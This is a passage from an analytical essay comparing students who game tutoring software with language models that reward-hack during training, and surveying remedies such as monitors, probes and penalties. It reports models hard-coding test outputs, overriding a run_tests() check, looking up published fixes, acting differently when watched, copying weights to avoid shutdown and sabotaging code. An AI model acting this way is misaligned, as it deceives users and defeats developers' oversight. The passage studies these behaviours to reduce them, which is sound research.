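Students with performance goals did not game the tutor more than others, though they might seem the closest match to a policy trained on test scores. This is probably because guessing adds errors and lowers the skill estimates the tutor displays, which hurts the performance these students care about. A focus on scores should lead to exploitation only where exploitation raises the score, as it does when a model is rewarded for passing visible tests and can get full marks by hard-coding the expected outputs.

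Researchers disagree about whether a trained model cares about its score in any sense. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that it need not. On his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a developer rewards a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise trash, approach it and put it away. The resulting robot picks up trash, but it need not value the reward or even represent it.

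The way training works supports this view. In a method such as GRPO, the reward is used to calculate the advantage and is not part of the model's input. A policy rewarded for hard-coding needs only a tendency to hard-code when it sees expected answers in a file. Several experiments are consistent with this. The models in the Countdown study each stuck to one way of cheating, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models often gave up when their first exploit failed, which is more like a habit than a determined search for reward.

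*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer Gwern Branwen, who objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms do predict the reward of each possible action and choose the action with the highest prediction. The methods in the coding experiments have no such step, but a large model could learn to do something similar in its own reasoning.

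The best reason to expect this is the variety of modern training. Suppose a developer trains a model in a thousand environments, each with its own grader. A trick such as adding a configuration file earns reward in a few of them. Working out what the grader checks, and then supplying it, earns reward in nearly all of them, including those where the grader accepts only honest work. Each success strengthens the same reasoning, so ordinary reinforcement could produce a model that pursues the grade even if nobody intended it. Language models also start with an advantage over Turner's robot, because they have read a great deal about tests and grading.

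So the two views conflict less than they seem to. The argument from variety shows how reward could become a goal, which is compatible with Turner's argument that it need not. Whether it has become one in a given model is an empirical question. The evidence on variety is mixed, since EleutherAI's small models hardly learned to exploit anything when exposed to 26 kinds of exploit.

One way to tell whether a model is acting from habit or pursuing the grade is to change what the grader rewards and see whether the model adapts. Habitual behaviour will stay much the same. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because a grader that rewards the intended behaviour gives both kinds of model the same reason to produce it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented documents about what the grader rewards.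 One copy of a model might read that graders reward short programs, and another that they reward long ones. If the two copies then write different programs for the same request, their beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference.

The researchers concluded that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that OpenAI's models are the clearest case. This finding is stronger evidence than a transcript in which a model mentions a grader, since a model can mention one without acting on it. But it does not show that a model pursues a grade everywhere. A model might pursue one when a task looks like a test and do something else when a user plainly wants a working program. It can also have fixed habits alongside the goal, just as a student can want a good grade and still click "Next" without thinking.

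### Exploitation and other misconduct

Two studies from 2025 found that models that learned to exploit tests also became worse at other things, which suggests that training does more than strengthen particular tricks.

In August of that year, Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues. In each, a user asked for something harmless, such as a poem, an email or a simple function, and said how they would judge it. The reply did well on that measure but badly on the task. The researchers filtered out replies that were harmful or dishonest.

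The models generalised well beyond their training examples. When allowed to choose a grader, they favoured those who knew less about the subject, and when writing their own reward functions, they wrote ones that always gave the maximum. One model tried to hack the chess software in 94% of games but seldom succeeded. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores. It sometimes wrote fantasies about dictatorship, or tried to copy its weights when told that it would be shut down.

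Two details limit how far this result applies to coding models. Models trained only on the coding examples did not show the unrelated misconduct, so it depended on the wider mixture of tasks. Taylor and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples rather than using reinforcement learning.

The second condition comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model some exploits through prompts or invented documents, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code.

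The researchers then changed the training prompts to describe exploiting the tests as acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but it no longer developed the other misconduct.

This is hard to explain if training strengthens only the rewarded action, because that action was the same in both cases, so the wording around it must have affected what else the model learned. A plausible explanation is that the model was trained on many texts in which people who cheat also lie and do harm. Rewarding forbidden cheating then strengthens all of these traits together, while rewarding permitted exploitation is more like teaching the model to play a game whose rules allow it. Baker's group made a similar distinction in 2004 between gaming, which uses a loophole, and cheating, which breaks a rule. In those terms, permission changed the model's behaviour from cheating to gaming.

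Learning exploits does not always lead to other misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned varied exploits through reinforcement learning and showed almost no other misconduct. But even when a model looks well behaved afterwards, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the problem so that it appears only when something in the prompt triggers it.

The student research has no real counterpart to the model experiments. Its questionnaires covered goals, attitudes and feelings, but not whether students who gamed a tutor also copied homework or lied. The model experiments are not evidence that gaming a mathematics tutor makes children more dishonest in general.

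### What the student misses and what the policy learns

The central difference lies in what happens afterwards. Gaming leaves a student untaught. Rewarded exploitation teaches a policy to exploit.

A student who games 30 of the 100 steps in a lesson mostly loses those 30 chances to learn, but can still learn from the other 70. Suppose a model in training exploits the tests on 30 of 100 problems and gets full reward for each. Like the student, it misses 30 chances to learn an honest method. Each reward also makes exploitation more likely on the other 70 problems, so there may be fewer honest attempts left to reinforce.

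The contrast is not absolute, because gaming can become a habit for students and they also learn tricks from each other. But this learning is a side effect of a lesson on scatterplots, and the tutor withholds credit for a step that a student has guessed. In training, the reward directly changes the model's behaviour. The contrast also disappears when a finished model is working for a user, because its weights stay fixed and it learns nothing from an exploit in that session.

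Effort is one of several ordinary features of student life that have no obvious equivalent in a policy. Students game partly to avoid work they find unpleasant, while a model has no known reason to prefer an easy route unless the trainer penalizes long answers. However, the number of steps can have a similar effect to effort, because each step is a chance to fail. If an honest solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 21% of attempts. An exploit that takes two such steps succeeds in about 90%. Training will favour the exploit because it succeeds more often, which will look like laziness to an observer.

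Fatigue is another reason students game. Many of the heaviest gamers in the ASSISTments study complained that they got tired and that there were too many problems and too many words. A student's gaming on a Friday afternoon may therefore be a poor guide to how the same student will behave on Monday. A model starts each session with the same weights, no matter how many problems it did before.

A student who stops gaming the tutor when the teacher comes over presumably knows that the teacher disapproves, and may be embarrassed. A model can also behave differently when it detects monitoring, but embarrassment isn't needed to explain this. Training may have rewarded good behaviour in settings that looked monitored, or the model may have inferred that the monitor affects its score.

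Students also have a personal stake in learning. A student who games the tutor during a fractions lesson will need fractions for algebra, and may later regret not learning them. A teacher can appeal to that interest. Held-out tests that expose a hard-coded program matter to the developer and the user, but nothing suggests that the policy itself would later benefit from having written an honest solution.

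### The user, the trainer and the teacher

People who complain that a coding model has gamed its tests may want different things from it. A user wants a program that works, and doesn't need the model to learn anything by writing it. A trainer wants a competent model, and treats most of the programs it writes during training as exercises to throw away.

The user and the trainer can therefore disagree about the same piece of work. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, finds that the project's developers have already published a fix, and copies it. The user may be delighted, but a trainer who meant to teach debugging has rewarded the model for searching. If the agent instead tries a sound approach but makes a small mistake, the user has a broken program, while the trainer has an attempt worth building on, provided that it earns some reward. Hard-coding is bad for both of them, because the user's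 program fails on the next input and the trainer's model becomes more likely to hard-code again.

The trainer's position is closer to a teacher's. Neither has much use for the finished exercise, and both can mistake correct answers for competence. But a trainer whose grader accepts a hard-coded program helps create the tendency to hard-code, whereas a teacher who marks a guess correct did not cause the student's dislike of mathematics by doing so.

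## What reduces exploitation in students and in models

A school that wants to reduce gaming can change the help its tutor gives, the penalty for a wrong answer, the software's response to gaming, or the exercises themselves. People who train coding models can change the same four things. Removing opportunities for exploitation should work on both students and models. Remedies that depend on students caring about marks or disapproval won't change a model's behavior in training unless the trainer builds them into the reward.

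### Delaying or removing help

According to Baker and colleagues, designers of the Cognitive Tutors split help into several levels partly because students had overused a feature that gave the answer on demand. Students abused these hint sequences too. Designers later added a delay before each further hint, or removed the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer.

In 2005, Murray and VanLehn tried a ten-second delay and advised students to ask for hints only when they needed them. Students asked for fewer hints but did no better overall. Those who knew least at the start may have done slightly better, but the study was too small to be sure.

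A more recent trial randomly assigned 1,976 seventh-grade students in the southeastern United States to different algebra programs for nine half-hour sessions. Some used ASSISTments with hints and immediate marking. Others worked on the same problems but could enter only one answer to each, and saw hints and marks only after finishing the set. Students in this second group could not guess until the software accepted an answer, or copy one from a hint.

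The researchers ran a gaming detector on the group with immediate help. They then used earlier test scores and other background data to estimate how much the other students would have gamed in that group. Delaying help changed the final test score, in standard deviations, by about

−0.10 + 0.10α

where α is a student's tendency to game. It is 0 for an average student, and a student at 1 has about 2.7 times the average odds of gaming at any moment. The average student therefore learned slightly less with delayed help, and a student at 1 broke even. Only about 5% of students were above 1, where the delay might have helped, and even that is uncertain. The researchers put the probability that heavier gamers fared relatively better with the delay at 90%.

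This is roughly what Baker and colleagues feared in 2004, when they warned of an arms race that could also deprive honest students of useful help. Restricting help only for students with little prior knowledge would not solve this, because many of those students use it well. Baker and colleagues preferred software that would detect gaming as it happened and respond only to the students doing it.

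Withholding information should also work on models, since a model can't copy an answer it can't reach. It has a similar drawback. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. But removing the answers does not necessarily stop a model from looking for them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had deleted later changes from project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Its model still searched the history in 21% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average (57% against 60%), so searching no longer seemed to help. In the 4% of attempts where the model did retrieve a solution, it succeeded 72% of the time.

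### Charging for attempts

The regression penalties at the University of British Columbia worked on students who minded losing marks. A prompt that threatens a model with lost marks does not lower its reward unless the trainer deducts them during training.

Even a real penalty for running tests can push training towards hard-coding. Suppose that passing all the tests earns a reward of 1 and each test run subtracts 0.05. An honest solution that takes six runs earns 0.70, while a hard-coded one that takes two earns 0.90. GRPO would then favour the hard-coded solution, whereas without the penalty both would earn 1 and it would favour neither.

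A limit on test runs should carry over better to models. Like Marmoset's tokens, it restricts how much the model can learn from the grader, regardless of why the model exploits the tests. It won't help if the model can read the expected answers in a file.

### Warnings, charts and instructions

Some remedies try to change how students use the tutor's help without changing the help itself. Walonoski (2006), in *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, added two warnings to ASSISTments. One appeared after a student made three wrong attempts in a row on each of three questions, and the other after a student clicked through to the answer on three questions.

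Students mostly carried on after a warning. Their next action was another hint request after 88% of the hint warnings and another attempt after 92% of the guessing warnings. The second figure is weaker evidence of ignoring the warning than it seems, because an honest student would also answer the question next, and about 45% of those attempts were correct.

Walonoski also put a chart of each student's actions on the screen, with green for correct answers, yellow for hints, and red for wrong answers and bottom-out hints. A teacher walking past could spot a long run of red, and Walonoski hoped that students would game less if they felt watched. Teachers liked the chart, and some asked to have it switched on for their classes, which helped disrupt the planned comparison groups.

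In the main test, Walonoski switched the warnings and chart on for 57 students who had been working without them and off for 70 who had been using them.

| Change | Gaming score per day before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 6.2 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Switched off | 3.6 | 0.8 | 78% |

Gaming fell in both groups. It fell by more points in the group that had the warnings and chart switched on, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and that group had started higher. In percentage terms, gaming fell slightly more in the group that had them switched off. Students may have learned not to game and not gone back to it, as Walonoski suggested, or gaming may have been falling anyway. The study did not measure whether the chart or warnings improved learning.

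The chart deters students only if they care what the teacher thinks, so there is little reason to expect a similar chart to deter a model. The chart also shows teachers where to look, and a log of an agent's commands can do the same for developers. During training, the log helps only if someone uses it to correct the reward.

Instructions can greatly reduce exploitation in a finished model, as the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* did with GPT-5. But they are a weaker safeguard in training, where the reward can contradict them. Golechha and colleagues instructed models not to use certain exploits during training, but the models mostly learned them anyway.

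Khalifa and colleagues tried the opposite on their number game by telling two models during training that they could override the check. The models did so almost every time, but hardly ever once the researchers removed that text from the prompt, so the habit evidently depended on it. The low rate does not show that the models had become better at the game, since they had spent their training overriding the check.

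### Extra exercises for students who game

In 2006, Ryan Baker's group tested the kind of targeted response it had called for two years earlier. An animated dog in the tutor looked pleased when a student made an effort and upset when the student gamed. The software also assigned extra exercises on the material that students had skipped by gaming. Students with the dog gamed less than a control group. Learning improved too, at least among those who received many of the extra exercises.

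Students received the dog's disapproval and the extra practice together, so the study can't show which of them helped. A model would need a reward penalty in place of the dog's disapproval. The extra practice would carry over more directly, by giving the model more problems of the kind it had exploited, with a grader it could not exploit. Most experiments on models have used a simpler method, detecting exploits and then penalising them or leaving them out of training.

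### Interventions on Qwen3-4B

The most systematic comparison of such responses is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its program. If the program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, and the program could pass without solving the problem.

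The model could not see the full set of tests. Withholding tests makes hard-coding difficult, but it did not protect the check here, because the model could replace the check without knowing what was in it.

In a first version of this environment, from December 2025, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of attempts before training. With no intervention, the model learned the exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of all answers to the test problems used the exploit successfully without solving the problem honestly.

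The researchers tried two responses to attempts that a monitor flagged. A penalty subtracted 3 from the reward, and screening left the attempt out of the weight update. One monitor was a perfect checker of whether programs were really correct, and others were copies of it with random errors added. The researchers also tested a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the finished program. They did three training runs in each setting.

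| Intervention | Exploitation | Honest coding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, penalty | About 0% | Better than after training without the loophole |
| Perfect checker, screening | 0.9% | Better than after training without the loophole |
| Checker with random errors, penalty | Lower than with screening | Worse than with screening |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run of three learned the exploit | Better than with the judge |
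| Judge, penalty | Reduced | Clearly impaired |
| Judge, screening | Two runs of three learned the exploit | Clearly impaired |
| Exploit permitted in the training prompt | Varied widely between runs | Worst with the most protective prompt |

Screening was weaker than a penalty partly because it only discards exploits, whereas a penalty makes them less likely. Even with the perfect checker, screening kept programs that solved the problem but also replaced run_tests(). Because those programs were rewarded, the model continued to replace the function.

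One run with a 90%-accurate checker learned to exploit despite the penalty. The rewards suggest why. An unflagged exploit earns 3.5 and a flagged one 0.5, so if the checker's accuracy is a, an exploit earns 3.5 − 3a on average. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and the checker wrongly flags a share 1 − a of honest attempts. Honest work then earns 0.5 + 3q − 3(1 − a) on average. Exploitation pays better when

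q < 2(1 − a)

At 90% accuracy, the threshold is 20%, about the share of training problems the model could solve at the start. If it could solve 35%, honest work would earn 1.25 on average and exploitation would earn 0.8. A monitor that works on easy problems may therefore fail on hard ones.

The version published in November 2026 used ten runs for each setting and trained for 400 steps instead of 200, and its results were less encouraging. With a basic probe or judge penalty, the model still learned the exploit in most runs. Compared with before training, it was only slightly better at honest coding with the judge penalty and slightly worse with the probe penalty.

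The first probe probably succeeded because it was trained on examples of the same loophole. The basic probe in the later version was trained on other material, which is all a developer has before discovering an exploit. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples from their own exploiting runs, it suppressed exploitation again. But a developer with such examples already knows about the loophole and could close it.

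Judges' performance on a fixed set of programs before training poorly predicted how useful they were in training. Four judges performed about equally well on the programs, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate, with random errors, did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Penalising visible signs of exploitation can also teach a model to hide them.

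Heavier penalties suppressed exploitation more often but could leave the model giving only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of runs in one setting, where the penalty was doubled and rose with the monitor's suspicion score.

Wong and colleagues had more success in two other environments, where models had learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses or to fill biographies with false details. A stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems together removed nearly all the exploitation that training had added. They still concluded that no method fully worked without some loss of performance, and that monitoring could not replace careful design of the training environment.

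### Changing the task

Easier problems reduced exploitation even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, which raised the share the model could solve at the start from 20% to 49%. The share of runs that learned the exploit fell from 100% to 60%. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average, and the trained models' solve rate on the same test problems was about 4 percentage points higher. Training for another 400 steps changed little, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the exploit.

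This fits how training works, because an exploit has less of an advantage when more honest attempts succeed. It does not conflict with Deng and colleagues' result for runs that started with the easiest problems, because those runs changed only the order of the problems.

Students, too, might game less if a tutor kept to steps they could manage. But both teachers and trainers eventually want success on the hard problems, so they can use easier ones as preparation but not as a permanent replacement.

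Closing the loophole is a better remedy where possible. A trainer can run the tests in a separate process that the submitted program cannot alter. This does not hinder honest solutions, because none of them needs to replace run_tests(), whereas removing a hint also affects students who would have learned from it. However, a trainer can close only the loopholes someone has found.

Faulty tasks can also leave an honest solver stuck. The Qwen Team built a judge that explores a software project, reads its tests, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The team did not report whether the filter reduced exploitation, but it addresses a problem like the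 one in the heavily gamed algebra lessons, where unclear hints and instructions may have led students to guess.

Turning a lesson into a game also changes the task, and the two games in the algebra trial had mixed results. In DragonBox, students free a dragon by isolating its box on one side of the screen, which is equivalent to solving for x. DragonBox students scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher than students using ASSISTments with immediate help, and the benefit varied little with their tendency to game the system. In From Here to There!, students turn one expression into another in as few steps as possible. Its average effect was close to zero, and it was probably worse than ordinary problems for students inclined to game the system.

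The games differed in many ways, so the trial cannot show which difference made DragonBox better. The researchers suggest that the more abstract goals of From Here to There! may have frustrated students who were inclined to game the system. Decimal Point had also produced better results than ordinary problems. A game's appeal to bored students is no reason to expect a story to help a model, though a clearer goal might help both students and models.

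### Less exploitation and more competence

A remedy can reduce exploitation without improving competence. Delaying help in the algebra trial removed the usual ways to game the tutor, but the average student learned slightly less. Baker and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2004.

The largest apparent improvement in both comes from the Qwen Team's behaviour monitor for coding agents. It checks the full record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as opening the published fix, and penalises those it finds. During training, a reviewing agent regularly looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list, so the team has in effect planned for agents to keep finding new ones. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

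| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. The rise in passes without a flagged shortcut is more encouraging, but the same kind of monitor was used for both training and evaluation, so any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass. The model may also have been able to solve some of the problems whose answers it used to look up, as Opus 4.8 apparently could. In that case, part of the 20-point rise reflects a change in behavior rather than ability.

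Wong and colleagues measured competence more directly by giving their trained models problems with the loophole closed, much as a post-test measures what students can do without the tutor's help. Without such a test, a school or developer may reward whatever its detector accepts. Baker and colleagues saw this risk in one of their own suggestions, an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading. It would reward students for trying to learn, "or at least persuading the software you were attempting to learn".
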